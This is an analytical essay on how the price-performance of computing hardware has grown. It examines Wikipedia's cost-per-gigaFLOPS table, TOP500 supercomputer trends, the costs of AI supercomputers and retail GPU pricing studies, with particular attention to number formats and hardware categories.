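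Over the eighty years, the doubling time lengthened, shortened until 2003 and then lengthened again. It is now about what it was between 1945 and 1964. This pattern fits neither a plain exponential nor a hyperexponential curve. An observer in 2003 would have had a good case for hyperexponential growth, because the doubling time had roughly halved twice, from 2.9 years to 1.4 and then to 0.75. It then rose to 1.3 years, whereas another halving would have brought it to about 0.4.

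The early doubling time depends heavily on how ENIAC's speed is measured, though. ENIAC had no floating-point arithmetic, so the table uses its 385 multiplications per second instead. It could also do about 5,000 additions per second, and counting those would lengthen the doubling time for 1945 to 1964 from 2.1 years to 3.5.

The slow growth from 1964 to 1984 depends heavily on the period's last machine, the Cray X-MP/48, which cost $18.75 million per gigaFLOPS. *Microwulf*, Calvin University's page about a small cluster from 2007, lists the Cray-2 of 1985 at about $4.36 million per gigaFLOPS. If the Cray-2 replaces the X-MP, the doubling time is 2.3 years before 1985 and 1.7 years from 1985 to 1997. Much of the apparent acceleration in the 1980s therefore comes from using the X-MP instead of the Cray-2, which appeared a year later.

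### Moving one endpoint

After 2003, the growth rate depends just as much on which rows are compared. From August 2003 to August 2007, the cost of a gigaFLOPS fell from $83.86 to $48.31, a 1.7-fold gain in price-performance with a doubling time of five years. Someone who used only those two dates would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. From August 2007 to March 2011, the cost fell to $1.80, a 27-fold gain with a doubling time of nine months, which is as fast as the growth from 1997 to 2003.

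The August 2007 row is Microwulf, which Joel Adams, a computer scientist at Calvin University, built with a student. It reached 26.25 gigaFLOPS on Linpack in FP64. Its parts cost $2,470 in January 2007, or $94.10 per gigaFLOPS. By August, Calvin University put the price of the same design at $1,256, or less than $48 per gigaFLOPS. The table uses the August price. With the January price, the cost of a gigaFLOPS would have risen between 2003 and 2007.

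Part of the apparent stagnation comes from the number format. The August 2003 row is KASY0, a cluster of 132 PCs at the University of Kentucky, and its $83.86 per gigaFLOPS is for FP32. Adams compared KASY0 with the August 2007 machine in FP64, where KASY0 cost about $210 per gigaFLOPS. Price-performance in FP64 improved 4.4-fold between the two, doubling every 1.9 years.

The argument from hundredfold gains also depends on starting in 1997. Price-performance in the table rose 223-fold from August 2007 to June 2013, so a hundredfold gain took less than six years, no longer than the designer's first interval. The slowdown between his first and second intervals is therefore not robust. The later slowdown is harder to remove by moving the dates, because price-performance rose only 18-fold in the almost twelve years from June 2013 to March 2025.

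### What the rows measure

AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015, later updated with the November 2017 version of the table) calls the list "not necessarily credible". AI Impacts checked a few rows and had trouble verifying at least one. Some of the speeds seemed to be theoretical peaks and others measurements. AI Impacts also found no clear reason why Wikipedia's editors had chosen these machines, or to expect them to be especially cheap for their speed.

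According to its heading, the table lists the platform with the lowest cost at each date, but some rows do not qualify. For November 2020, it lists a PC with three graphics cards at 3.14 cents per gigaFLOPS, but also the more expensive PlayStation 5 at 3.88 cents and Xbox Series X at 4.11 cents. At least one price is also inconsistent with the table's own figures. The December 2013 row lists a machine that delivered 4.848 teraFLOPS for $681.84, which is 14.1 cents per gigaFLOPS, but gives the price as 12.41 cents.

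The KASY0 row shows how much the cost per gigaFLOPS depends on numerical precision and on whether performance is peak or measured. In a press release, the University of Kentucky (2003) announced that the $39,454.31 cluster had reached 471.5 gigaFLOPS on an FP32 version of Linpack, or just under $84 per gigaFLOPS. On the usual FP64 version it reached 187.3 gigaFLOPS, or $211 per gigaFLOPS. Supercomputing Online's *University of Kentucky Supercomputer breaks $100 per GFLOPS* gives its theoretical FP64 peak as 531 gigaFLOPS, or about $74 per gigaFLOPS. Its FP32 peak was 1,062 gigaFLOPS, or $37 per gigaFLOPS. All four costs are correct, and the highest is nearly six times the lowest.

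The May 2000 row is KASY0's predecessor, KLAT2, at $640 per gigaFLOPS, which is also a measured FP32 figure. *KLAT2's ScaLAPACK Numbers*, by the team that built it, gives a measured speed of 64.5 gigaFLOPS and a peak of 179.2, which the team said it would never see. The team submitted the measured result to the TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the organisers rejected it because they accepted only 64-bit results, a rule Wikipedia's table doesn't have.

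Most of the table's prices for machines after 2011 are based on peak speeds, but the number format changes from FP64 to FP32 in 2013, to FP16 in 2017 and back to FP32 in 2020. The August 2012 row is a $3,000 desktop computer with four AMD Radeon 7970 cards, which had a peak of 16 teraFLOPS in FP32 and 4 in FP64. The table lists its FP64 cost of 75 cents per gigaFLOPS. Its FP32 cost was about 19 cents, less than that of the PlayStation 4 in the June 2013 row. The table therefore shows a 3.5-fold improvement over those ten months, although FP32 price-performance got slightly worse.

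The October 2017 row lists a PC with three AMD RX Vega 64 cards at 2.73 cents per gigaFLOPS. This price is based on the PC's peak FP16 speed of 75 teraFLOPS. In FP32 it reaches only 38 teraFLOPS, which raises the price to about 5.4 cents. The June 2017 row probably uses FP16 as well, because it lists 50 teraFLOPS for a machine that had Radeon Vega Frontier Edition cards and cost less than $3,000. Reaching that speed in FP32 would have taken four cards at about $1,000 each.

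Using peak FP32 speeds throughout changes both the size of the slowdown and its date:

| Machine | Cost per gigaFLOPS in Wikipedia's table | Cost at peak FP32 speed | Doubling time since previous row, Wikipedia | Doubling time since previous row, peak FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLAT2, May 2000 | $640 | $230 | – | – |
| KASY0, August 2003 | $83.86 | $37 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Four Radeon 7970s, August 2012 | 75¢ | 18.75¢ | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
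| Three RX Vega 64s, October 2017 | 2.73¢ | 5.4¢ | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| RX 9070 XT, March 2025 | 1.23¢ | 1.23¢ | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |

Wikipedia's table mixes number formats, and it shows price-performance growing without slowing until October 2017 and then almost stopping. Measured only in FP32, price-performance doubled every 1.2 years until 2012 and around every three years afterwards. The slowdown therefore came earlier than the table suggests, and growth since 2017 has been faster than it shows.

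The changes of format also explain why two AI Impacts results differ. Using the 2017 edition of Wikipedia's table, AI Impacts estimated that costs fell tenfold about every five years, meaning price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, and saw no break in the trend. But its separate series of FP32 prices showed much slower improvement in the years before 2015. Wikipedia's prices fell 27-fold between August 2012 and October 2017, while the gain in FP32 was only 3.5-fold. The rest of the fall came from starting with FP64 and ending with FP16.

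The FP32 figures support only part of the designer's argument. He was right that growth slowed after 2012, and the slowdown was larger than he thought, since the gain from August 2012 to March 2025 was 15-fold in FP32 rather than 61-fold. But the figures don't indicate that growth was slower from 2003 to 2012 than in the three years before. A single drop in the growth rate fits them at least as well as a gradual slowdown. The doubling time since 2017 is 3.5 years, which might suggest further slowing, but it would be 2.7 years if the period ended with the RX 7600 in 2023.

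FP32 is the only format that allows a comparison across all these machines, but it is not the obvious choice for every buyer. TechPowerUp, a website with a database of graphics cards, lists the RX 9070 XT's FP64 speed as 1.521 teraFLOPS, which works out to 39 cents per gigaFLOPS. FP64 price-performance has therefore not doubled since 2012. The main reason is that games do not need FP64, and AMD built the new card to run it at one thirty-second of its FP32 speed, while the 2012 cards ran it at a quarter.

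FP16 gives the opposite impression, though it is unclear which speed to use. AMD lists 48.7 teraFLOPS for the card's ordinary arithmetic units and 195 for its matrix units, which resemble NVIDIA's tensor cores. TechPowerUp lists 97.3 teraFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT and RX 9070 review* lists 389, twice AMD's matrix figure, which suggests that it includes sparsity. At 195 teraFLOPS, the cost per gigaFLOPS is 0.31 cents, and FP16 price-performance has doubled every 2.4 years since October 2017. For programs that can run on the matrix units, price-performance has therefore grown almost as fast since 2017 as FP32 price-performance did before then.

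### Computers, cards and consoles

The prices in the table also cover different things. The clusters and desktop computers include processors, memory and power supplies, while the 2022 and 2025 rows are graphics cards alone. The three NVIDIA RTX 3080 cards in the November 2020 row cost $700 each, and the rest of that computer cost about $740. With three RX 9070 XT cards instead, the same computer would cost about $2,540, or 1.7 cents per gigaFLOPS. Price-performance for whole computers therefore improved 1.8-fold between November 2020 and March 2025. The table shows a 2.6-fold improvement because its 2025 price leaves out the rest of the computer.

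Console prices are hard to compare with the prices of bare cards. A PlayStation includes everything needed to run a game, which makes its cost per gigaFLOPS look high next to a card's. But its maker also earns money from games and can sell the console for little more than it costs to produce, so the console's price partly reflects how the maker chooses to charge for games.

Even for a single card, the list price may not be what people pay. TechSpot's review *AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT* (March 2025) questioned whether a price of around $600 would last, and the page has since listed the card at $730. At that price a gigaFLOPS costs 1.5 cents, and the nominal gain since August 2012, measured in Wikipedia's mixture of formats, falls from 61-fold to 50-fold.

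Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a card runs a particular program. Tom's Hardware found that Intel's Arc B580 ran its test games up to 17 per cent faster than the older Arc A770, although the B580's peak speed is about a quarter lower (14.6 teraFLOPS against 19.7). A table of cost per gigaFLOPS would show some improvements of this kind as declines in price-performance.

### From supercomputers to PC clusters to GPUs

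The biggest drops in cost in the table happened when builders turned to a cheaper category of hardware. The machines up to 1984 include supercomputers with specialised processors that manufacturers sold in small numbers. The rows from 1997 to 2007 are Beowulf clusters, groups of ordinary PCs that share a calculation over a network. From 2011 on, builders relied on gaming hardware, and most of the speed came from GPUs.

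According to NASA's history of the project, the first Beowulf cluster linked 16 Intel 486 processors and ran at 50 megaFLOPS, about a twentieth of its designers' goal. In 1996, two 16-processor machines with newer Pentium Pro chips and a faster network each reached a gigaFLOPS for $50,000 while simulating the universe. Wikipedia's 1997 row appears to describe the same two machines, at $30,000. NASA attributed the appeal of clusters to the mass market for PCs, which delivered faster parts at constant or falling prices. Office and home users had already paid for the development of those parts.

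A rough calculation separates this change from ordinary progress. The Calvin University page estimates that IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, cost about $439,000 per gigaFLOPS, using its measured speed and an estimated price of $5 million. Price-performance improved 43-fold from the Cray X-MP in 1984 to Deep Blue, doubling every 2.4 years. The Beowulf clusters of 1997 were another 15 times cheaper per gigaFLOPS. Together, the two factors account for the table's 625-fold gain, which is a doubling every 1.4 years.

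Deep Blue is an imperfect stand-in for the supercomputers of 1997 because its designers built it to play chess, but the University of Kentucky's estimates show the same pattern. In a press release, the university estimated that a supercomputer cost $1 million per gigaFLOPS in about 1993. By that estimate, the doubling time was about 2.1 years from the X-MP to 1993 and less than ten months from 1993 to the Beowulf clusters of 1997.

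Clusters then continued to improve quickly, partly for reasons unrelated to chips. As processors became cheaper, the network made up a growing share of the cost. Clusters on the June 2003 TOP500 list that used the cheap, standard type of network averaged less than 8.5 per cent of their peak speed. KASY0 used the same type of network with a new wiring plan and reached over 35 per cent in FP64. The network accounted for less than 11 per cent of its cost. A series for chips alone would not show this improvement.

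The change to GPUs became practical in 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming system that lets graphics cards run calculations other than graphics. SLAC Today, a California physics laboratory's newsletter, described the result as a grassroots movement in do-it-yourself supercomputing. The table shows the effect in the 27-fold gain between Microwulf and HPU4Science, a $30,000 cluster from March 2011 that used gaming hardware. Some of that gain may come from a change of measure, because Microwulf's figure is for measured FP64 and the table doesn't give the number format for HPU4Science.

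KASY0 and the four-Radeon desktop of 2012 are easier to compare because their peak speeds are available in both FP64 and FP32. Between them, price-performance rose 99-fold in FP64 and 198-fold in FP32. If the price-performance of PC clusters had kept doubling every 1.9 years, as it did in FP64 between KASY0 and Microwulf, it would have risen only 28-fold by 2012. On this estimate, moving to GPUs brought a one-time gain of about 3.5-fold in FP64 and 7-fold in FP32.

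Removing that factor makes the later slowdown smaller. In FP32, the doubling time for 2003 to 2012 becomes 1.9 years instead of 1.2, compared with 3.2 years from 2012 to 2025. Even this difference is uncertain. With Microwulf's January price instead of its August price, the price-performance of PC clusters doubled only every 2.9 years, and the underlying pace hardly changed when GPUs took over. The table clearly shows that the rapid gains of 1997 to 2012 have ended, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the change came from slower hardware improvement and how much from the end of a series of switches to cheaper categories.

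Defenders of the hyperexponential curve are relying on another switch of this kind. In the two earlier cases, scientists adopted cheaper hardware that was already mass-produced for another market. AI developers have since moved in the opposite direction, from gaming cards to specialised data-centre chips. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 costs 2.6 cents per gigaFLOPS in FP16, more than eight times as much as the RX 9070 XT with its matrix units. Buyers accept the higher cost because data-centre chips have more and faster memory and better connections to one another, which a table of cost per gigaFLOPS doesn't measure.

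## The TOP500 list and AI supercomputers

The forum argument for a slowdown also cites the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, which uses a single benchmark, whereas Wikipedia's table mixes different measures. A new list has come out twice a year since 1993. Owners run the benchmark, FP64 Linpack, divide the number of operations by the running time and submit the result. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* that owners take part voluntarily and report their own results, with almost no independent checks.

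The list contains no prices, however, so a faster machine may be better value or may simply have cost more.

### Three series

The list gives three series: the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the 500th, and the combined speed of all 500. The fastest machine's speed rose from 1 teraFLOPS in June 1997 to 1 petaFLOPS in June 2008, doubling every 1.1 years. From June 2013 to June 2022 it rose from 33.86 petaFLOPS to 1,102 petaFLOPS, doubling every 1.8 years.

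The table shows all three series, with the doubling time since the previous row in brackets. The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

| List | First place | 500th place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaFLOPS | 0.42 gigaFLOPS | about 1.1 teraFLOPS |
| June 2008 | 1.03 petaFLOPS (1.1 years) | 9.0 teraFLOPS (1.0 years) | 11.7 petaFLOPS (1.1 years) |
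| June 2013 | 33.86 petaFLOPS (1.0 years) | 96.6 teraFLOPS (1.5 years) | 223 petaFLOPS (1.2 years) |
| June 2022 | 1,102 petaFLOPS (1.8 years) | 1,650 teraFLOPS (2.2 years) | 4,400 petaFLOPS (2.1 years) |
| November 2026 | 2,198 petaFLOPS (4.4 years) | 2,857 teraFLOPS (5.6 years) | 19,570 petaFLOPS (2.1 years) |

The performance of the 500th-ranked machine grew more slowly after 2008, while the top machine and the list's total kept up most of their earlier pace until 2013. According to Benhari and colleagues, a 2015 analysis by the list's authors, Erich Strohmaier, Hans Meuer, Jack Dongarra and Horst Simon, found a slowdown starting in 2008, but covered only machines with a single type of processor. Benhari and colleagues see a clear break in 2013, after which growth is slower but still exponential, at the pace of Moore's law. *Green HPC* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, dates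 the break to the second half of 2013 and finds it in peak speeds as well as measured ones, so programs using the hardware less efficiently cannot fully explain the slowdown.

The trend since 2022 is less clear. The speed of the first-place machine has doubled only once and that of the 500th has not doubled at all, which suggests continuous slowing. The combined speed of all 500 machines has kept doubling every 2.1 years, which suggests that growth slowed once, in 2013, and has been steady since. These measures differ because speed has become concentrated near the top of the list. Five machines now exceed an exaFLOPS (a thousand petaFLOPS), and together they account for 38 per cent of the combined speed. In June 2022 only Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, exceeded an exaFLOPS, and it accounted for 25 per cent.

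The sum is a better guide to the shape of the curve than first place, which depends on a single machine and on whether its owner submits it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. The current leader is nevertheless a Chinese machine, LineShine, which the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen put on the list in June 2026.

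Even the sum is unreliable over short periods. It grew only 4.4 per cent between June and November 2026, a rate that would double it in eight years. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives the sum for November 2025 as 14,990 petaFLOPS, and it grew 31 per cent over the following year. LineShine accounted for nearly half of that increase.

### Dennard scaling and the limit on power

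One proposed cause is the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard described how a smaller transistor could run faster without the chip getting hotter. Suppose that each generation of chips shrinks every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ of about 1.4. If the voltage V falls by the same factor, the capacitance C (the charge the transistor stores per volt) also falls by κ, and the switching frequency f can rise by κ. A transistor's power use is proportional to CV²f, so it changes by

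(1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ², or about one half.

Each transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each uses half the power, so the chip uses no more power than before. Twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often can do 2.8 times as many operations. With a new generation every two years, speed at constant power would double every 1.3 years, close to the pace of the early TOP500.

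The voltage could not keep falling, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when switched off. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy for each switch falls only by a factor of κ. A chip with a fixed power budget then gains a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.8, and its speed doubles every four years. Designers can exceed that rate with better circuits.

*BACKUS* (2019), a paper on software for supercomputers, and *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) both date the end of Dennard scaling to 2005. According to *Thermodynamic Computing*, cooling then began to dominate the cost and performance of a system. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead of making one core faster, but this could not sustain the old doubling every 18 to 24 months. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), on computing for climate science, interprets the record of microprocessor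 speed as an S-curve that is levelling off.

The dates are a problem for this explanation, since the speed of the first-place machine kept doubling every year until 2013, eight years after Dennard scaling ended. Builders could sustain that pace for a while by using more processors and more electricity, and by adding GPUs, which do more arithmetic per watt than ordinary processors. Growth in electricity use has since slowed. Pilz and colleagues list Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that took first place in 2013, at 24 megawatts. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, and El Capitan, the American machine in second place, draws 30. The figure for Tianhe-2 may not cover the same equipment, but power has roughly doubled in thirteen years while the speed of the first-place machine has risen 65-fold.

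Most of that gain had to come from energy efficiency. The Green500 ranks the same machines by operations per watt, and Benhari and colleagues report that its best efficiency rose from 4.5 gigaFLOPS per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023. That is a doubling about every 2.6 years. If power grows slowly, total speed cannot grow much faster than efficiency, so the end of Dennard scaling plausibly explains both the size of the slowdown and its delay. It is also a reason to expect a lasting drop in the growth rate, because nobody has found a way to resume Dennard scaling.

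Heat also affects price-performance, even though the hardware price excludes electricity. A chip that cannot run all its transistors at full speed because of heat does less arithmetic for the same manufacturing cost.

### Fewer new machines

Machines have also begun to stay on the list longer. Benhari and colleagues calculate that the average stay has been 1.4 years, but new entries fell to about 100 a year from 2020. Because the list has 500 places, that rate implies an average stay of about five years. The researchers link the decline in new entries to outside factors such as geopolitics and funding.

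By a rough calculation, ageing accounts for less than a third of the shortfall in growth. If the average stay lengthened from 1.4 to 5 years, the average age of a listed machine rose from about 0.7 to 2.5 years, and the list fell 1.8 years further behind the newest hardware. At the old pace of one doubling every 1.1 years, that lag equals about 1.6 doublings. Between June 2013 and November 2026 the sum doubled only 6.5 times, but the old pace would have produced about twelve doublings. Ageing lowers growth only while the average age is rising, so once machines stay for a steady five years, the sum again grows at the pace of new hardware and budgets.

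Turnover has since fallen further. The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new machines in November 2025. A year later the list had 27, the fewest in its history. At that rate, the average stay on the list would eventually exceed nine years.

In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's compilers conclude that growth has "shifted toward AI factories", meaning the enormous clusters of the large cloud companies, and do not blame technology for the slowdown. The article adds that these buyers have made memory and other components hard to obtain. If so, the weak growth in 500th place since 2022 partly reflects who gets the chips. A shortage could also make scientific computing more expensive even if chip design had not slowed, and we cannot distinguish these two causes from the list alone.

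### What governments paid

The main problem with using the TOP500 to measure price-performance is that it records speed but not price. A machine's speed is its price-performance multiplied by its budget, so the growth rate of speed is the sum of the growth rates of price-performance and budgets. A slowdown in the list could therefore come entirely from budgets growing more slowly, or faster budget growth could be hiding a larger slowdown in price-performance.

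Public prices make it possible to check this for a few machines. The US Department of Energy bought all four machines in the table, three for Oak Ridge and El Capitan for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The prices are approximate contract values, except for Summit's, which is Pilz and colleagues' estimate in 2025 dollars. The speeds are each machine's best Linpack result.

| Machine | First listed | Price | Measured FP64 speed | GigaFLOPS per dollar |
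|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | November 2012 | $97 million | 17.6 petaFLOPS | 0.18 |
| Summit | June 2018 | $200 million | 148.6 petaFLOPS | 0.74 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | $600 million | 1,353 petaFLOPS | 2.3 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | $600 million | 1,809 petaFLOPS | 3.0 |

El Capitan is 103 times as fast as Titan, which works out to a doubling of speed every 1.8 years. But El Capitan also cost about six times as much, so price-performance rose only 17-fold, doubling every 3.0 years. Correcting for general inflation would shorten the price-performance doubling time to about 2.7 years.

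Rising budgets were therefore supporting the list's performance growth after 2013. Budgets may have grown even faster before then, but that would not explain why performance per dollar improved so slowly afterwards. KASY0, a PC cluster built at the University of Kentucky in 2003, cost $211 per gigaFLOPS on the same FP64 benchmark. Titan cost about $5.50 per gigaFLOPS, a 38-fold improvement in just over nine years, or a doubling roughly every 1.8 years. The comparison probably understates the earlier growth, because KASY0 was a cheap cluster of ordinary PCs and Titan was a national laboratory's flagship. By this measure, growth in FP64 price-performance slowed along with growth in speed.

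Four machines cannot show whether the slower pace is steady. The doubling time is 2.7 years from Titan to Summit, 2.5 from Summit to Frontier and 5.8 from Frontier to El Capitan. The last two figures depend on which Frontier score is used. They become 3.1 and 3.4 years with its first score of 1,102 petaFLOPS, which was lower than its later one. The department also announced the Frontier and El Capitan contracts in the same year, 2019, so the prices reflect what suppliers expected to deliver several years later.

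The prices are uncertain. Titan was an upgrade that reused cabinets from an older machine, so its price is probably too low and the real improvement since then is probably somewhat larger. Pilz and colleagues warn that published contract values may be planned rather than final costs and may include several years of operation. Government laboratories also pay less than other customers. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge received a discount of nearly 50 per cent on Summit's GPUs, and that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as national laboratories. If a laboratory lost half its discount, its measured price-performance would fall even if the hardware were the same.

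### What Linpack misses

A GPU's FP64 speed is also a shrinking part of what its buyer pays for, because chip makers now favour shorter number formats. Lux, a machine that AMD and the Department of Energy added to the list in November 2026, can reach 317 petaFLOPS in FP64, 20 exaFLOPS in FP8 and 40 exaFLOPS in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Only the FP64 speed contributes to its rank.

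Two machines with similar ranks can differ greatly in their value for AI. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, reaches 560 petaFLOPS on Linpack, and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, reaches 440. Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's FP8 speed at nearly seven times Fugaku's. LineShine, which also has no GPUs, speeds up only 3.6-fold when it switches from FP64 to a mix of shorter formats. Only 291 of the 500 machines have GPUs or other accelerators, so the list is at best an indirect record of GPU progress.

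The shift to lower-precision formats probably holds back FP64 price-performance today, but it cannot have caused the 2013 break, because NVIDIA's first data-centre chip with tensor cores appeared in 2017.

Linpack also makes FP64 performance look better than it is on some other workloads. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaFLOPS on Linpack but only 22 on HPCG, which depends much more on moving data, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Benhari and colleagues caution that owners tune the top machines heavily for Linpack, so scores may be a poor guide to performance on other scientific work.

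Most of the largest AI clusters are not on the TOP500 list, though Eagle is. Cloud companies gain little from being listed, and running the benchmark takes an expensive machine away from paying work. xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips in March 2025. At the H100's FP64 speed of 34 teraFLOPS per chip, their combined peak is 6.8 exaFLOPS. Even with a Linpack score well below that peak, Colossus would probably have taken first place easily.

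If the list included Colossus at its peak speed, the speed of the fastest machine would have doubled every 1.5 years from June 2013 to March 2025, and the slowdown would look milder. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus cost $7 billion, more than eleven times the price of El Capitan. Adding the missing machines would make the list a better record of the world's computing power, but not of price-performance.

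### Price-performance of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset because the TOP500 covers AI machines poorly. They searched company announcements, news reports and the TOP500 itself, and found about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a machine only if it had chips suited to AI and at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

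They then fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Speed here means peak speed in 16-bit formats, without sparsity.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90 per cent confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.54-fold | 2.35–2.74 | 0.74 years |
| Number of chips | 1.60-fold | 1.45–1.78 | 1.5 years |
| Speed per chip | 1.60-fold | 1.49–1.71 | 1.5 years |
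| Hardware cost | 1.92-fold | 1.76–2.11 | 1.1 years |
| Power | 1.95-fold | 1.77–2.15 | 1.0 years |
| Price-performance | 1.36-fold | 1.29–1.42 | 2.3 years |

Pilz and colleagues compare the growth in AI supercomputers' speed with that of the top machine on the TOP500, which they put at 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, citing *Green HPC*. That rate fits the list after 2013 but is too low for the whole period. It would have multiplied speed by about 50,000 in 29 years, but the top machine's speed rose a millionfold between 1997 and 2022 alone. AI supercomputers' speed has still grown faster than the top machine's did even in the TOP500's best years, when it grew about 1.9-fold a year.

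On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70 per cent of that growth in speed, and better price-performance for the rest. Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost implies that price-performance grew 1.32-fold a year, close to the 1.36-fold that Pilz and colleagues estimated directly. They project that, if the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will be 100 times as fast as Colossus but cost $200 billion, nearly 30 times as much. A dollar would then buy only about 3.5 times as much speed.

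Speed per chip also rose faster than price-performance because chips became more expensive. Hardware cost grew 1.92-fold a year and the number of chips 1.60-fold, so the cost per chip, including its share of servers and network, rose about 20 per cent a year. Using speed per chip as a proxy for price-performance would give a doubling time of 1.5 years instead of 2.3.

The choice of number format has a similar effect. If each machine is rated by its highest speed in any format from 8 to 32 bits, price-performance grows 1.51-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Pilz and colleagues prefer the 16-bit trend because many early machines supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers commonly trained models with it. They also did not want their forecasts to assume that formats would keep getting shorter.

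Costs are the weakest part of the data. Where no cost was published, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by a recent price, added Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and network, and subtracted 15 per cent for bulk discounts. They expect 90 per cent of the estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Since the allowances and the discount are the same for every machine, the fitted trend mostly reflects chip prices. It would not show, for instance, if networks became a larger share of the cost or if buyers lost their discounts during a shortage. The confidence interval on price-performance does not include this kind of error.

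Summit shows how large the error can be. Colossus is about 57 times as fast as Summit at 16-bit precision and, at $7 billion, cost 35 times as much, so price-performance improved only 1.6-fold in almost seven years. At 1.36-fold a year, it would have improved eightfold. Summit started up in 2018 and is outside the fitted trend, and Oak Ridge's large discount explains part of the gap. But even if Summit had cost twice as much, the gain would be only 3.3-fold, a doubling every 3.9 years. The 2.3-year doubling time is probably more relevant to companies buying at market prices than to government laboratories, and it depends on those prices being right.

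The dataset also can't show whether growth in price-performance is speeding up or slowing down. Almost all the speed comes from a few kinds of chip. NVIDIA's V100 dominated from 2019 to 2021, the A100 was the most common by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of total speed by July 2024. The trend therefore depends largely on two changes of generation, from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100, which are enough to estimate an average rate but not to tell whether that rate is changing.

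## Retail graphics cards since 2006

Retail graphics cards provide a much larger sample than supercomputers. NVIDIA and AMD have released hundreds of models since 2006, many with a published speed and a recommended launch price. Even so, estimates of how fast FP32 price-performance has grown differ between studies of largely the same cards. The estimated time for a tenfold gain ranges from 5 to 17 years, equivalent to doubling every 1.5 to 5.1 years.

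### Five years or seventeen

The earlier estimate of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years comes from AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which combined peak FP32 speeds with launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia's lists of cards.

The study also used archived pages from Passmark, a website that benchmarks graphics cards and ranks them by performance per dollar. The highest scores appeared and disappeared, which suggested errors, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards instead. That value doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold gain in about 12 years. In late 2017, the best performance per dollar at launch prices had not improved for almost a year, but similar pauses had been common before, so the researchers did not count this one as a slowdown.

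The researchers also warned that they had searched for errors whenever a result looked unbelievable. Any remaining errors therefore probably favour results they expected.

In 2018 the research organisation Median Group analysed 223 NVIDIA and AMD cards and found that price-performance rose tenfold every 5 years. At least two of its choices could have affected the result. It gave more weight to cards with higher price-performance, so a card with 100 times the price-performance of another counted ten times as much. It also included cards from before 2006. Epoch AI later listed 15 of these and could find a published FP32 speed for only one, so the source of the other 14 speeds is unclear. If those speeds were too low, the trend would be too steep. Epoch AI also found problems in Median Group's estimates, which Median Group then corrected.

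The slowest estimate comes from AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which uses retailers' selling prices. AI Impacts collected 38,138 prices for 352 cards from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and adjusted them for inflation. To exclude one-off bargains, it removed the cheapest 5 per cent in each ten-day period, then fitted a trend to the best value that remained. The price of FP32 performance fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years. At launch prices from late 2007 to early 2020, the rate was tenfold every 12.5 years.

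Starting the launch-price series in 2011 instead lengthens its figure to 13.5 years. Discounts on older cards can account for the rest of the gap. In early 2011, the card with the lowest selling price per gigaFLOPS was AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 but by then cost $185. This made the lowest selling price about 10 cents per gigaFLOPS, compared with 13.5 cents for the lowest launch price. If the two had converged by 2020, this initial difference alone would lengthen the figure from 13.5 years to about 17. AI Impacts preferred the longer figure because it was closer to what buyers paid, but the launch-price figure is probably the better guide to how quickly new cards improved.

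The number format made an even bigger difference. AI Impacts found that price-performance grew tenfold every 10 years for FP16 and every 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. NVIDIA's tensor cores perform only this kind of operation, and cards that had them offered about three times the price-performance of the rest. Without this single jump in a five-year record, growth would be tenfold about every eight years, close to the result for ordinary FP16.

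### Epoch AI's 470 cards

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged Median Group's data on 223 cards with data on 413 cards from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019). They removed duplicates, variants with identical specifications and cards released before 2006. This left 470 cards by NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance for all the cards together and for several subsets.

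| Cards | Number | Doubling time of price-performance | 95 per cent interval | Doubling time of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 2.31 years |
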